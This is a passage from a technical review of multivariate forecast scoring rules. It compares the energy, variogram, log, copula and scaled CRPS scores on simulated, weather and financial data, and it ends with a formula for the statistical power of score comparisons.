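The formula in the paper also defines distance as the sum of squared differences, without the square root. This may be a slip in notation, because the paper describes the score as measuring both accuracy and sharpness. If the calculations followed the formula as written, the terms for the spread would cancel exactly, leaving only the squared error of the forecast mean. The energy scores would then not measure how well each model represented uncertainty.

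## The energy score tested on wrong correlations and unequal scales

Economists and epidemiologists have adopted the energy score partly because a few extreme outcomes cannot determine how it ranks forecasts. The same property makes it less sensitive to some errors, especially wrong correlations.

### Why outliers cannot dominate

A forecast's energy score grows without limit as the outcome moves away from the forecast. However, rankings depend only on the difference between two forecasts' scores, and with the usual exponent of 1 this difference is bounded across all outcomes.

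The limit uses the Wasserstein-1 distance $W(F, G)$. Imagine turning forecast $F$ into forecast $G$ by moving probability from place to place. $W(F, G)$ is the average distance the probability travels under the most efficient plan. Such a plan pairs each draw $X$ from $F$ with a draw $Z$ from $G$ so that $E\lVert X - Z\rVert = W(F, G)$. For any outcome $y$, the triangle inequality gives

$$\bigl|\,\lVert X - y\rVert - \lVert Z - y\rVert\,\bigr| \le \lVert X - Z\rVert,$$

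so the average distances from the two forecasts to the outcome differ by at most $W(F, G)$. For a second, independent pair $X'$ and $Z'$,

$$\bigl|\,\lVert X - X'\rVert - \lVert Z - Z'\rVert\,\bigr| \le \lVert X - Z\rVert + \lVert X' - Z'\rVert,$$

so the average distances between draws differ by at most $2W(F, G)$. The energy score contains half of that distance, which adds another $W(F, G)$ at most. Therefore

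$$|\mathrm{ES}(F, y) - \mathrm{ES}(G, y)| \le 2\,W(F, G).$$

The difference between two log scores has no such limit. In the earlier example with ten towns, the Wasserstein distance between the Gaussian forecast and the true t distribution is about 0.5, so their energy scores never differ by more than about 1. On a day with a squared Mahalanobis distance of 90, the Gaussian's log score is 24 worse than the t's, but its energy score is about 0.07 better. On such a day, both forecasts are almost equally far from the outcome on average. The energy score also improves as the average distance between a forecast's own draws increases, and this distance is slightly larger for the Gaussian (4.36 against 4.20). Averaged over all days, the Gaussian's energy score is still worse, but only by 0.006, or 0.3% of the true distribution's expected score.

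The energy score also barely separates the two imperfect forecasts in that example. Its divergence is 0.0058 for Forecast A, which has the right correlations but Gaussian tails, and about 0.0052 for Forecast B, which has the right tails but no correlations.

### The small cost of a wrong correlation

A short calculation shows why correlations matter so little. The average squared distance from a forecast to an outcome is

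$$E\lVert X - y\rVert^2 = \lVert y - \mu\rVert^2 + \text{the sum of the variances},$$

and the correlations do not appear in it. An energy score with an exponent of 2 would ignore them completely. With an exponent of 1, they matter only because the average of a square root differs from the square root of an average.

Pinson and Tastu (2013), in *Discrimination ability of the Energy score*, drew 1,000 outcomes from a Gaussian distribution for two quantities. On these outcomes they scored the true distribution and forecasts with a wrong mean, variance or correlation, using 1,000 draws from each forecast. Errors in the mean raised the average energy score by up to about 20 times its best value. Errors in variance raised it by up to about 60%, and errors in correlation by up to about 7%.

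This ordering partly reflects the size of the errors tested, because the means were off by as much as 15 standard deviations. Error size explains the correlation result less well, because the 7% rise is for a forecaster who treats two perfectly correlated quantities as independent. If the true correlation is 0.8, as in the earlier example of two neighbouring towns, ignoring it raises the expected energy score by only 2.9%.

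Pinson and Tastu also derived an exact formula for the rise when any number of quantities are perfectly correlated. The rise is 7.4% with two quantities and levels off below 15% with many. The table compares this case with a more realistic one, in which every pair has a true correlation of 0.5 and the forecaster again assumes zero.

| Quantities | Log-score divergence, true correlation 0.5 | Rise in energy score, true correlation 0.5 | Rise in energy score, true correlation 1 |
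|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.144 | 0.9% | 7.4% |
| 10 | 2.27 | 1.7% | 13.4% |

Going from two quantities to ten multiplies the log-score divergence by 16 but only doubles the relative rise in the energy score.

Pinson and Tastu present their formula as an upper bound for errors in correlation, but it applies only when the forecast correlation has the right sign. Forecasting a correlation of −1 when the true correlation is +1 raises the energy score by 22%.

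Analysts usually estimate the energy score from draws, and the resulting simulation error makes small differences harder to detect. Pinson and Tastu describe a wind-power application with 645 quantities and a year of hourly forecasts. With only ten simulations per forecast, computing the average score took more than 12 hours on eight processor cores.

### Small changes can still be detectable

Many later papers cite this result as evidence that the energy score detects wrong dependence poorly. Ziel and Berk object that a percentage change is the wrong measure. The Diebold–Mariano statistic, the mean score difference divided by its standard error, can be large even when the mean difference is tiny, if the difference varies little from one occasion to the next.

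Percentage changes also depend on where a score's zero lies. In one of Ziel and Berk's simulations, the true correlation is −0.8 and the forecast correlation is 0.3. The energy score rises by about 5%, the variogram score by 25% and the Dawid–Sebastiani score by about 175%. Measuring both quantities in half-degrees instead of degrees would double every value and add a constant to all the Dawid–Sebastiani scores. The Dawid–Sebastiani increase would then fall to 44%, but the Diebold–Mariano statistic would not change.

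Ziel and Berk repeated the two-quantity experiment with 512 outcomes and 16,384 draws per forecast. With a true correlation of zero, the energy score gave a Diebold–Mariano statistic of about 4 or more, which is strong evidence, when the forecast correlation was at least 0.4 or at most −0.5. Forecasting a correlation of 0.4 raises the expected energy score by only 0.5%. The Dawid–Sebastiani score, which suits Gaussian data especially well, did only slightly better, reaching 4 at 0.4 and −0.4. The variogram score reached 4 only at 0.6 and −0.5.

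In a second experiment, Ziel and Berk avoid comparing large errors with small ones by choosing six errors that all have the same log-score divergence, 0.35. The true distribution is Gaussian with standard deviations of 1 and a correlation of 0.71. The exact increases in the expected energy score vary widely across the six errors.

| Error in the forecast | Rise in expected energy score |
|---|---|
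| Both means too high by 0.77 | 26.7% |
| One mean too high by 0.32, the other too low by 0.32 | 7.1% |
| Variances 2.6 times too large | 7.3% |
| Variances about half what they should be | 2.7% |
| Correlation of 0 | 2.1% |
| Correlation of 0.89 | 0.4% |

With 256 outcomes, the energy score's average Diebold–Mariano statistic was nevertheless between about 3 and 8 for all six errors, compared with 5 to 9 for the Dawid–Sebastiani score. The energy score can detect a rise of 0.4%, but it needs more data than the Dawid–Sebastiani score. The statistic grows with the square root of the number of outcomes, so raising it from 3 to 5 takes about 2.8 times as many outcomes.

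The energy score had a clearer advantage in another simulation, where the data were not Gaussian. The simulated household takes one shower each morning, at 6:00, 7:00 or 8:00, and its electricity use peaks in that hour. One wrong forecast gets the distribution for each hour right but treats the hours as independent, so it predicts no shower on 30% of mornings and three showers on 4%. Another is a Gaussian with the correct mean and covariance matrix. With 32 outcomes, the energy score had an average statistic of at least about 4 against all seven wrong forecasts. The variogram and Dawid–Sebastiani scores each failed to detect some of them, and the average CRPS failed to detect the forecast with independent hours.

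Sixteen draws per forecast were far too few for most of the errors. Three errors needed about 1,000 draws, and even 16,384 may not have been enough for the two subtlest.

Ziel and Berk recommend the energy score as the main measure for joint forecasts, with a significance test and other scores as a check. Their argument against percentage changes is convincing, but the recommendation goes further than their evidence. Their simulations cover between two and nine quantities, and every test includes the true distribution as one of the forecasts. *Online Multivariate Regularized Distributional Regression for High-dimensional Probabilistic Electricity Price Forecasting* (2025) still describes the energy score as weak at detecting covariance errors, especially above ten dimensions, and reports it alongside the log, variogram and Dawid–Sebastiani scores. A later benchmark with many more kinds of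 error favours the log score.

A smaller exponent may help. Stock (2022), in *Investigations on the discrimination ability of multivariate scoring rules*, agrees that percentage changes are not enough and tests exponents between 0 and 2. The energy score usually separates forecasts better when the exponent is small. This fits the calculation above, in which an exponent of 2 removes the correlations altogether. As the exponent approaches zero, the energy score, after subtracting a constant and rescaling, approaches

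$$E\log\lVert X - y\rVert - \tfrac12 E\log\lVert X - X'\rVert,$$

and Stock shows that this limit is a strictly proper score for a broad class of distributions.

### Scoring dependence separately

Ziel and Berk also propose a score that treats dependence as a separate component. For each quantity, the evaluator replaces the observed value $y_i$ with its rank $u_i = F_i(y_i)$, the probability of a value no higher than $y_i$. The joint distribution of these ranks is the copula, which describes how the quantities depend on one another regardless of their individual distributions, or margins. The proposed score multiplies a score for the margins by a score for the copula:

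$$\mathrm{MCS}(F, y) = \left(\sum_{i=1}^{d} a_i\,\mathrm{CRPS}(F_i, y_i)\right) \times \mathrm{CS}(C, u).$$

Here $C$ is the forecast copula, the $a_i$ are positive weights, and $\mathrm{CS}$ can be an energy score computed on the ranks.

In the example with a true correlation of −0.8 and a forecast of 0.3, this score rises by 12%, more than twice as much as the energy score. Yet it had less statistical power in the experiment with six equally severe errors, where its average Diebold–Mariano statistics were 2 to 5, compared with 3 to 8 for the energy score.

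The ranks cause a deeper problem because Ziel and Berk's proof that the copula score is strictly proper uses ranks from the true margins, which nobody knows. If the evaluator uses the forecast's margins instead, a forecaster can improve the score by making the margins too wide. Outcomes then look less extreme, so their ranks cluster around 0.5, where the score is lowest. For a single rank, the energy score of a uniform forecast is $u^2 - u + \tfrac13$, which averages 0.167 when the margin is correct. For Gaussian data, doubling the forecast standard deviation lowers the average to 0.115.

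Ziel and Berk address this by ranking the $u_i$ for each quantity across the test period and spacing them evenly between 0 and 1. This removes the clustering but makes a forecast's score on one day depend on the outcomes on other days.

Fissler and Hoga (2024) prove in *How to Compare Copula Forecasts?* that no score for the copula alone can avoid the difficulty. Suppose the temperatures in two towns are independent within winter and within summer, but summer is 20°C warmer in both. A proper score for copulas would have to give independence the lowest expected score in each season, and therefore over both seasons combined. But across the two seasons, the towns' temperatures are strongly dependent, because both are higher in summer. A forecaster who does not know the season should forecast this dependence, and the score would penalise that forecast.

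The exception is when all the forecasts share the same correct margins. The log score then separates neatly into

$$-\log f(y) = -\log c(u) - \sum_{i=1}^{d}\log f_i(y_i),$$

where $c$ is the copula density and the $f_i$ are the marginal densities. The sum is the same for every forecast and cancels from the comparison.

For other cases, Fissler and Hoga propose a two-step test that compares the margins first, then compares the copulas only if the margins are about equally good. In simulations, the test attributed differences to the right component almost every time, and it detected copula errors more often when the margins were closer to correct. A proper score for the whole joint distribution can also rank such forecasts, but it cannot show whether the higher-ranked forecast has better margins or better dependence.

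### Volatile days count more

Like the CRPS for Covid deaths, the energy score gives more weight to quantities with a larger spread. Bolin and Wallin illustrate the problem for the CRPS with two Gaussian quantities that have standard deviations of 0.1 and 1. Doubling the forecast standard deviation adds 0.009 to the expected CRPS for the first quantity and 0.092 for the second, but it adds 0.32 to the expected log score for each.

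This weighting can favour the worse model. Suppose model A doubles the standard deviation of the first quantity and gets the second right, while model B gets the first right and overstates the second by 30%. Model A has the lower total CRPS penalty, 0.009 against 0.011, despite its 100% error. Its log score penalty is higher, 0.32 against 0.06.

Bolin and Wallin give a formal definition of local scale invariance, the property that the log score has and the CRPS lacks. Let the true distribution $G$ have location $\mu$ and scale $\sigma$, and let the forecast $F_t$ have the same shape but a location of $\mu + t\sigma r_1$ and a scale of $\sigma + t\sigma r_2$. The numbers $r_1$ and $r_2$ fix the kind of error, and $t$ its size relative to the true spread. For small $t$, the common scores satisfy

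$$S(F_t, G) - S(G, G) \approx s(G, r)\,t^2.$$

A score is locally scale invariant if $s(G, r)$ does not depend on $\mu$ or $\sigma$. For a Gaussian forecast whose mean is off by $t\sigma$, the log-score penalty is $t^2/2$ for any $\sigma$. The CRPS penalty is approximately $\sigma t^2/(2\sqrt{\pi})$, so it is proportional to the true spread.

In real data, a few locations can account for much of the average score. Bolin and Wallin fitted a model to daily counts of pedestrians on 227 street segments in Stockholm. Removing about 20 of the busiest segments cut the average CRPS in half. In maps of weather or pollution, the most isolated stations are the hardest to predict from their neighbours, so they count most in the average.

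This weighting is sometimes appropriate, as it can be for large disease outbreaks. Where equal weight is preferable, Bolin and Wallin propose the scaled CRPS,

$$\mathrm{SCRPS}(F, y) = \frac{E|X - y|}{E|X - X'|} + \tfrac12\log E|X - X'|.$$

The first term measures the error relative to the forecast's spread, and the second penalises a wide forecast. The score is locally scale invariant and requires only the two averages used in the CRPS.

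The same construction works for joint forecasts if distances between points replace absolute differences, which gives a scaled energy score. Write $e_F$ for the average distance between two draws from the forecast and $e_G$ for the same average under the true distribution. Because the energy score is proper, the average distance between a forecast draw and an outcome is at least $\tfrac12(e_F + e_G)$. The expected scaled score is therefore at least

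$$\tfrac12 + \frac{e_G}{2e_F} + \tfrac12\log e_F.$$

This expression is smallest when $e_F = e_G$, where it equals the true distribution's expected score, so no forecast can do better in expectation than the true distribution.

In one of Bolin and Wallin's simulations, the volatility of a series changed over time and the competing models overstated or understated one standard deviation. The scaled CRPS picked the correct model about as often as the log score did, and the CRPS did considerably worse. Unlike the CRPS, the scaled CRPS cannot score a single-number forecast, because it is undefined when all the draws in a forecast are identical.

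Ólafsdóttir, Rootzén and Bolin (2024), in *Fast and robust cross-validation-based scoring rule inference for spatial statistics*, add a compromise called the root score,

$$\frac{E|X - y|}{\sqrt{E|X - X'|}},$$

for which the weight of an observation grows with the square root of its spread. They use these scores to fit spatial models by predicting each observation from all the others. On July temperatures across the contiguous United States from 1940 to 2023, this was more than a hundred times faster than maximum likelihood and gave better predictions.

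### Capping the distance

Bolin and Wallin call a score robust if, for any given forecast, it stays bounded however extreme the outcome. Neither the CRPS nor the energy score meets this definition, even though the difference between two forecasts' energy scores is bounded. This bound, $2W(F, G)$, is large when the forecasts are far apart, so a single occasion can still carry a lot of weight.

Their robust CRPS stops counting distance beyond a chosen limit $c$:

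$$\mathrm{rCRPS}(F, y) = E\min(|X - y|, c) - \tfrac12 E\min(|X - X'|, c).$$

One test used 100 simulated observations of a spatial process, with a large random error added to one of them. The outlier made choosing the wrong model more likely under every score, but the increase was smaller for the robust versions of the CRPS and scaled CRPS. Without an outlier, the robust versions performed about as well as the originals.

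The robust CRPS is proper because the capped distance $\min(|X - y|, c)$ has a property that holds only in one dimension. For joint forecasts, an evaluator can replace it with $1 - e^{-\lVert X - y\rVert/c}$, which also levels off at large distances and gives a proper score in any number of dimensions.

The limit $c$ is the same for every observation, so it gives little protection against outliers where the forecast is very precise. If a quantity has a standard deviation of 0.01, an error of 1 is extreme, but a limit of 2 does not reduce it. Making $c$ proportional to the true spread would solve this, but the true spread is unknown. Bolin and Wallin leave open how to build a proper score that protects against errors that are large relative to the true spread.

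### Quantities in different units

When a forecast covers quantities in different units, its energy score depends on the choice of units. Suppose a joint forecast covers temperature, with a standard deviation of 2°C, and air pressure, with a standard deviation of 8 hectopascals. If the forecaster converts pressure to pascals, its standard deviation becomes 800, and the distance between a draw from the forecast and the outcome is almost entirely a difference in pressure. The conversion alone could move a model with poor temperature forecasts up the ranking. Changing the scale of a variable does not affect rankings by the log score.

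Unequal scales also make the energy score less sensitive to errors in dependence. Ignoring a correlation of 0.8 raises the energy score by 2.9% when both quantities have the same standard deviation, but by only 0.3% when the standard deviations are 0.1 and 1. The log-score divergence is 0.51 in both cases.

The scaled energy score does not solve this problem, because it divides by one overall distance, and the quantity with the largest numbers dominates that distance. The scaling puts calm and volatile days on a similar scale, but not the quantities within a single forecast.

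The simplest remedy is to divide each quantity by a standard deviation from past data before computing the energy score, using the same divisors for every forecast and outcome. Dividing by each forecast's own standard deviation would make the score improper, because a forecaster could shrink every distance by claiming enormous uncertainty. For one Gaussian quantity, an honest forecast would score 0.56 on average, while an extremely wide one would approach 0.23.

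Even when the quantities are in the same units, some combinations of them can have a very small spread. For example, when two quantities are almost perfectly correlated, each may vary a great deal while their difference hardly varies. An error in the spread of that difference has little effect on the energy score but can have a large effect on the log score.

Yi and Seo (2026) encountered this in *Learning joint predictive distributions from observations with coordinate-aware covariance bounds*, with forecasts for 96 weather stations in South Korea. Their neural network predicts a joint Gaussian distribution for five quantities, including air pressure at the station and at sea level, which are nearly collinear. To keep the covariance matrix valid, the network imposes a minimum on certain spreads. In the first version, this minimum made the forecast variance of the difference between the two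 pressures about ten times too large one hour ahead and about four times too large 48 hours ahead.

Lowering the minimum improved the log score at all six forecast horizons but worsened the energy score at five of them. The worse energy scores reflected a real decline in the forecasts of temperature, humidity and wind speed, which had become 1.1 to 2.3% worse by the CRPS.

Yi and Seo then kept the original minimum and had the network predict the pressure difference directly. The log score improved by 1.65 to 2.15 per station, a large gain, while the average energy score improved by only 0.26%. The improvement was obvious when they scored the pressure difference separately, as its CRPS was 40 to 67% lower.

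## The variogram score tested on simulated and financial data

Yi and Seo saw how much their pressure forecasts had improved only when they scored the difference between two pressures. The variogram score examines such differences for every pair of quantities. Scheuerer and Hamill (2015) introduced it in *Variogram-Based Proper Scoring Rules for Probabilistic Forecasts of Multivariate Quantities* because the energy score, then the only common score for joint forecasts made of simulations, has limited ability to detect wrong correlations. The name comes from geostatistics, where a variogram describes how much measurements at two places typically differ.

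If two quantities both have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ and their correlation is $\rho$, their difference has a variance of $2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$. Raising the correlation from 0 to 0.8 therefore cuts this variance by 80%.

### A calculation for three towns

Suppose the temperatures in three towns follow a Gaussian distribution, each with a mean of 10°C and a standard deviation of 2°C, and every pair has a correlation of 0.8. One forecast is the true distribution, and the other treats the towns as independent. With order $p = 0.5$, the score compares the square root of each observed difference with the forecast's average for that square root. For a Gaussian difference $D$ with mean zero and standard deviation $s$,

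$$E|D|^{1/2} = 0.822\sqrt{s}.$$

Under the correct forecast, $s = 2\sqrt{2 \times 0.2} = 1.26$, so the expected square root is 0.925 for every pair. Under the independent forecast, $s = 2.83$ and the expected square root is 1.383. The calculation below is for observed temperatures of 12, 13 and 11.5°C.

| Pair | Difference | Square root | Squared error, correct forecast | Squared error, independent forecast |
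|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towns 1 and 2 | 1.0 | 1.000 | 0.006 | 0.146 |
| Towns 1 and 3 | 0.5 | 0.707 | 0.047 | 0.456 |
| Towns 2 and 3 | 1.5 | 1.225 | 0.090 | 0.025 |
| Total | | | 0.14 | 0.63 |

The independent forecast scores worse because it predicted larger differences between the towns than occurred. It would score better on a day with temperatures of 8, 10 and 13°C, with 0.85 against 2.61 for the correct forecast, but such days are rare when the correlation is 0.8. Over all days, the correct forecast averages 0.46 and the independent one 1.09.

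The wrong correlation therefore raises the expected variogram score by 136%, compared with 4% for the energy score. Ziel and Berk pointed out that percentages are a poor way to compare scores, so it also helps to compare how quickly the evidence builds up. The expected gap reaches two standard errors after at most 12 days with the variogram score and after about 6 days with the log score.

### Scheuerer and Hamill's simulations

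Scheuerer and Hamill tested the variogram score on simulated outcomes with 5 or 15 quantities, drawn from a Gaussian or a Poisson distribution (a distribution for counts). They compared the score at orders 0.5, 1 and 2 with the energy and Dawid–Sebastiani scores, using forecasts with incorrect means, variances or correlations. They checked whether the true distribution had the best average score.

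The variogram scores were clearly better at detecting wrong correlations, and the energy score again reacted weakly to them. According to Alexander and colleagues, who review the results, only the variogram score of order 0.5 had no ranking problems. When the true distribution was Poisson, each of the other four scores had some ranking problems and could rank a wrong model first.

All five scores are proper, so none of these wrong models can have a better expected score than the true distribution. A wrong model can rank first only through random variation or because its expected score equals that of the true distribution. The Dawid–Sebastiani score, for example, gives a Poisson distribution the same score as any other distribution with the same mean and covariance matrix.

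Scheuerer and Hamill also found the variogram score more sensitive to correlations in real forecasts of wind speed at five Colorado wind parks. Alexander and colleagues objected that the simulated distributions were too simple to represent financial data, which have changing volatility and heavy tails.

### Eight financial models take turns as the truth

Alexander and colleagues used three sets of daily data, each with eight series: exchange rates against the US dollar from 1999, US Treasury interest rates with maturities from six months to 20 years from 1994, and commodity price indices from 1991. All three end in June 2018. They fitted eight models to each set:

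- Two take the distribution of each series directly from past data.
- Four use factor quantile regression, which estimates the quantiles of each series from a few factors common to all eight. Two of these filter out noise, and the other two average over many resampled fits.
- Two are GARCH models, in which large shocks raise volatility for a while. One keeps the correlations constant and the other, called DCC-GARCH, lets them change.

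The first six models describe dependence with a Gaussian copula. Each type has two versions, one fitted to the past 250 days and the other to the past 2,000. The GARCH models always use 2,000 days.

At the start of each quarter, each of the eight models forecast the next day's joint distribution. The researchers then took each model in turn as the truth, drew 5,000 outcomes from its forecast and scored all eight models on them. They did this on 50 dates for exchange rates, 66 for interest rates and 82 for commodities, which gave nearly 1,600 experiments for each of four scores: the energy score and the variogram score of orders 0.5, 1 and 2.

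They measured discrimination in three ways. The mean relative score divides a wrong model's score by the true model's score on each outcome and averages the ratios. The error rate is the share of individual outcomes on which a wrong model scores better than the truth. The discrimination heuristic, which extends a measure from Pinson and Tastu, is the average over all eight models of

$$\frac{\text{average score of the model}}{\text{average score of the true model}}.$$

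A heuristic of 1 means that the score does not separate the models from the truth on average.

When DCC-GARCH was the true model for exchange rates, the worst model's mean relative score exceeded the true model's by only 25% under the energy score, but by more than 100% under the variogram score of order 1 and more than 200% under order 0.5. The variogram score of order 2 ranked a wrong model ahead of the true one around the end of 2017, even with 5,000 outcomes.

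The scores were less reliable with samples of 100 outcomes. Under the variogram score of order 0.5 or 1, the GARCH model with constant correlations, which is very similar to DCC-GARCH, could score better than the true model. The energy score also sometimes ranked two less similar models above the true one, and under the variogram score of order 2, every wrong model shown beat the true model at least once.

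| Score | Error rate with DCC-GARCH as the truth | Average heuristic over all truths and data sets |
|---|---|---|
| Variogram, order 0.5 | 31–32% | 2.79 |
| Variogram, order 1 | 39–42% | 5.30 |
| Variogram, order 2 | 50–54% | 78.13 |
| Energy | 39–42% | 1.23 |

Alexander and colleagues conclude that the variogram score performs best with order 0.5 in most settings. The error rates support this, and order 0.5 had the highest heuristic in most individual cases. The average heuristic seems to favour order 2, but they explain that a few enormous values inflate that average, with one model's average score reaching about 4,700 times the true distribution's.

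There were exceptions. The variogram score of order 2 always had the highest heuristic when the true model was one of the factor quantile models that filter out noise. On interest rates, the energy score often had a lower error rate than the variogram score of order 1, although order 0.5 still did best.

The study did not include the log score, so it cannot show whether any variogram score detects errors better than the log score does. Including it would have been difficult because the models that take their distributions directly from past data have no density.

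### Why order 2 looks both best and worst

A simple Gaussian example reproduces much of this pattern. Suppose all the quantities have the same mean, and a forecast has the right correlations but its standard deviations are all too large or all too small by a factor of 3. The table shows the ratio of the forecast's expected score to the true distribution's. The last column shows how often the narrow forecast scores better than the true distribution on a single outcome when there are two quantities.

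| Variogram score | Ratio, three times too wide | Ratio, three times too narrow | Narrow forecast beats the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order 0.5 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 33% |
| Order 1 | 8.0 | 1.8 | 41% |
| Order 2 | 33.0 | 1.4 | 54% |

The energy score's ratios are only 1.5 and 1.2. Order 2 gives by far the largest ratio for a forecast that is too wide, but the smallest of the three orders for one that is too narrow. This probably explains the exception for factor quantile models. Those that filter out noise usually give much narrower forecasts than the other models, so when one of them is the true model, most of the wrong forecasts are too wide.

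The variogram score of order 2 can have an error rate above 50% because squared differences are very skewed. Most are well below their average, and on those outcomes a forecast of small differences scores better than the true distribution. The true distribution makes up the gap on a few outcomes with large differences. Heavy tails make this worse, because the sampling error of an average squared difference depends on the fourth power of the differences. The kurtosis of the monthly changes in the study's 24 series ranges from 3.5 to 14.6, compared with 3 for a Gaussian.

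Error rates for single outcomes overstate the problem for an analyst who averages over many days. For the narrow forecast with two quantities, the expected gap reaches two standard errors after about 16 outcomes with order 0.5 and about 40 with order 2. For the wide forecast, order 2 needs the fewest outcomes to reach that level.

### Blind spots

A bias shared by all variables cancels out in the variogram score. This mattered little in the financial study, because average returns and rate changes are close to zero, but it can matter a great deal for temperatures.

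The same cancellation hides errors in how much all the quantities move together. Suppose the true standard deviations are 1 and the correlations are 0.5, so each difference has a variance of 1. A forecast with standard deviations of 2 and correlations of 0.875 gives the differences the same variance, since $2 \times 4 \times 0.125 = 1$. If this forecast and the correct one are both Gaussian with equal means for all the quantities, they get the same variogram score of any order on every outcome. Interest rates of different maturities often rise and fall together, which may be why the energy score did relatively well on them.

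The score also uses only one number from the distribution of each difference, the average of its $p$-th power. In the temperature example, a forecast that two towns will differ by exactly 0.855°C gets the same score of order 0.5 as the true distribution, because the square root of 0.855 is 0.925. It ignores the sign of the difference, so a forecast that the first town will be 2°C warmer than the second scores the same as a forecast that it will be 2°C colder.

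Unequal means make wrong correlations harder to detect. If temperatures in two towns each have a standard deviation of 2°C and their true correlation is 0.8, ignoring the correlation adds 0.21 to the expected score for that pair when the means are equal. It adds only 0.03 when the means are 2°C apart, because much of the difference between their temperatures is then predictable. Subtracting each town's long-run average from the forecasts and outcomes before scoring restores most of the lost sensitivity.

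Because of these blind spots, analysts pair the variogram score with a score that is sensitive to means and margins, such as the average CRPS or the energy score. The average CRPS easily detects the doubled standard deviations in the example above. If the forecast and the truth are both Gaussian with correct margins and equal means, the expected variogram score is lowest only at the correct correlations, so the two scores together detect any error.

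For some other distributions, neither the average CRPS nor the variogram score can detect a misspecified forecast. Suppose each of three towns is equally likely to have a warm or a cold day, but the number of warm towns is always odd. Any two of the towns are independent, so a forecast that treats all three as independent has the right margins and the right distribution of differences between towns. The average CRPS and the variogram score therefore give it the same score as the true distribution. The log score is worse by 0.69 every day, because the forecast gives each possible outcome a probability of one in eight instead of one in four. The energy score also detects the error in expectation, because it is strictly proper.

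### Choosing the order and the weights

Allen (2023), in *Weighted scoringRules*, attributes the popularity of order 0.5 to Scheuerer and Hamill's recommendation. According to the software documentation *variogram_score_multivariate*, lower orders make the score more robust to outliers by giving less weight to large differences.

The order of the variogram score can determine which of two wrong forecasts ranks first. If one forecast makes the standard deviation of a Gaussian difference 50% too large and another makes it 50% too small, they tie under order 1. The wide forecast ranks first under order 0.5 and the narrow one under order 2.

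The order also affects how the score treats positive and negative correlations. Ziel and Berk observed that the variogram score is more sensitive to positive correlations, while the energy and Dawid–Sebastiani scores are equally sensitive to both. If two quantities with equal means and variances are uncorrelated, forecasting a correlation of 0.5 raises the expected variogram score of order 0.5 by 2.2 times as much as forecasting −0.5. With order 2, the two increases are equal, because the variance of a difference changes linearly with the correlation.

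Jordan and colleagues note that the weight for each pair is a matter of expert judgment. For spatial forecasts, analysts can make the weights inversely proportional to distance, because values at nearby places usually depend on each other more strongly and distant pairs add mostly noise.

The choice of weights can also reverse a ranking. Suppose two towns 10 km apart have a correlation of 0.8, and a third town, 50 km from both, has a correlation of 0.2 with each. The first forecast gets the nearby pair right but treats the distant town as independent. The second gets the distant town's correlations right but gives the nearby pair a correlation of 0.7. With standard deviations of 1, order 0.5 and equal weights, the divergences are 0.0056 for the first forecast and 0.0049 for the second, so the second is better. With weights of 1 for the nearby pair and 0.2 for the other pairs, the divergences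 are 0.0011 and 0.0049, so the first is better. An analyst should therefore fix the order and the weights before seeing the results.

### Transforming forecasts before scoring them

Pic and colleagues show that the variogram score is one example of a general method. The analyst applies the same transformation $T$ to the forecast and the outcome, then uses any proper score $S$ on the result:

$$S_T(F, y) = S(T(F), T(y)).$$

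A proper score remains proper when it is applied to outcomes transformed by a function $T$. If outcomes follow $G$, the transformed outcomes follow $T(G)$, and no forecast for them has a lower expected score than $T(G)$. A weighted sum of proper scores is also proper if the weights are non-negative. The variogram score is such a sum. It transforms each pair into $|y_i - y_j|^p$ and scores the forecast mean of this quantity by its squared error.

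For the energy company in the ten-town example, the natural transformation is the total of the ten quantities. Forecast B, which ignores the correlations, scored better on both the log score and the average CRPS than Forecast A, which gets the correlations right but has Gaussian tails. Forecast A, the one the company should use, scores much better on the CRPS of the total, with a divergence of about 0.008 compared with 0.12 for B.

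Other transformations check a particular kind of dependence. Pic and colleagues propose a power-variation score for forecasts on a grid, which tests whether the forecast is as rough or smooth as the real field. For each square of four neighbouring grid points, it uses

$$T(y) = |y_{\text{top left}} - y_{\text{top right}} - y_{\text{bottom left}} + y_{\text{bottom right}}|^p$$

and scores the forecast mean of this quantity by its squared error. The result is small for a smooth field and large for a jagged one.

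The test used simulated Gaussian fields on a 20-by-20 grid, with 500 outcomes in each run. All four wrong forecasts had correct margins. In two, correlations faded too quickly or too slowly with distance, and the other two were too rough or too smooth. The variogram score detected all four errors, but the power-variation score separated the wrong forecasts from the truth more clearly, especially those with the wrong smoothness. The energy score did not significantly detect either smoothness error, but the average of energy scores computed on small patches of the grid did.

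The power-variation score is more sensitive because it uses only 361 small squares, while the variogram score with equal weights uses 79,800 pairs, many of them pairs of distant, nearly independent points. However, the power-variation score cannot detect errors that affect only the dependence between distant points. It also cannot detect a bias that changes at a steady rate across the grid, because such a bias cancels within each square.

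Transformations can also focus the variogram score on extremes. *Evaluating forecasts for high-impact events using transformed kernel scores* (2022) introduces threshold-weighted versions of the energy and variogram scores. For example, an analyst studying simultaneous heat in several towns could replace every temperature below 30°C with 30°C, in both the forecast and the outcome. The variogram score then ignores temperature differences among towns below 30°C. This transformation keeps the score proper, unlike multiplying it by a weight that depends on the outcome. Allen cautions that weighting can change the ranking of two imperfect forecasts and may make the score less powerful overall, but any difference it detects is usually easier to interpret.

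Nguyen (2026), in *corrscore*, applies the variogram score to forecasts of whole correlation matrices, treating each correlation as a quantity. The ordinary score reacts weakly to changes near 1 or −1, where small changes can matter most to an investor who relies on diversification. Nguyen therefore stretches the scale near these limits before scoring. A change from 0 to 0.09 remains about 0.09 on the new scale, while a change from 0.90 to 0.99 becomes 1.60. On real market data, the transformed score discriminated better mainly in periods when correlations came close to the limits, and its advantage was uneven elsewhere.

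## A benchmark in which the log score detects the most errors

*Regions of Reliability in the Evaluation of Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts* (Marcotte, Zantedeschi and colleagues, 2023) provides the strongest experimental evidence for keeping the log score. The paper measures how often common scores detect 19 kinds of forecast error in problems with 16 to 4,096 quantities. No other score matched the log score across all these tests, and none of the others reliably detected missing correlations.

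### Statistical power

The power of a test is the probability that it detects a difference that really exists. Here the test asks whether a wrong forecast has a worse average score than the true distribution. Let $\mu$ be the expected difference between the two scores on one occasion and $\sigma$ its standard deviation. Over $n$ independent occasions, the average difference is approximately normal with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. An evaluator who accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm rejects the forecast when the average exceeds 1.645 of these standard deviations, so

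$$\text{power} \approx \Phi\!\left(\sqrt{n}\,\frac{\mu}{\sigma} - 1.645\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. A score that cannot detect an error at all has a power of 0.05, the false-alarm rate.

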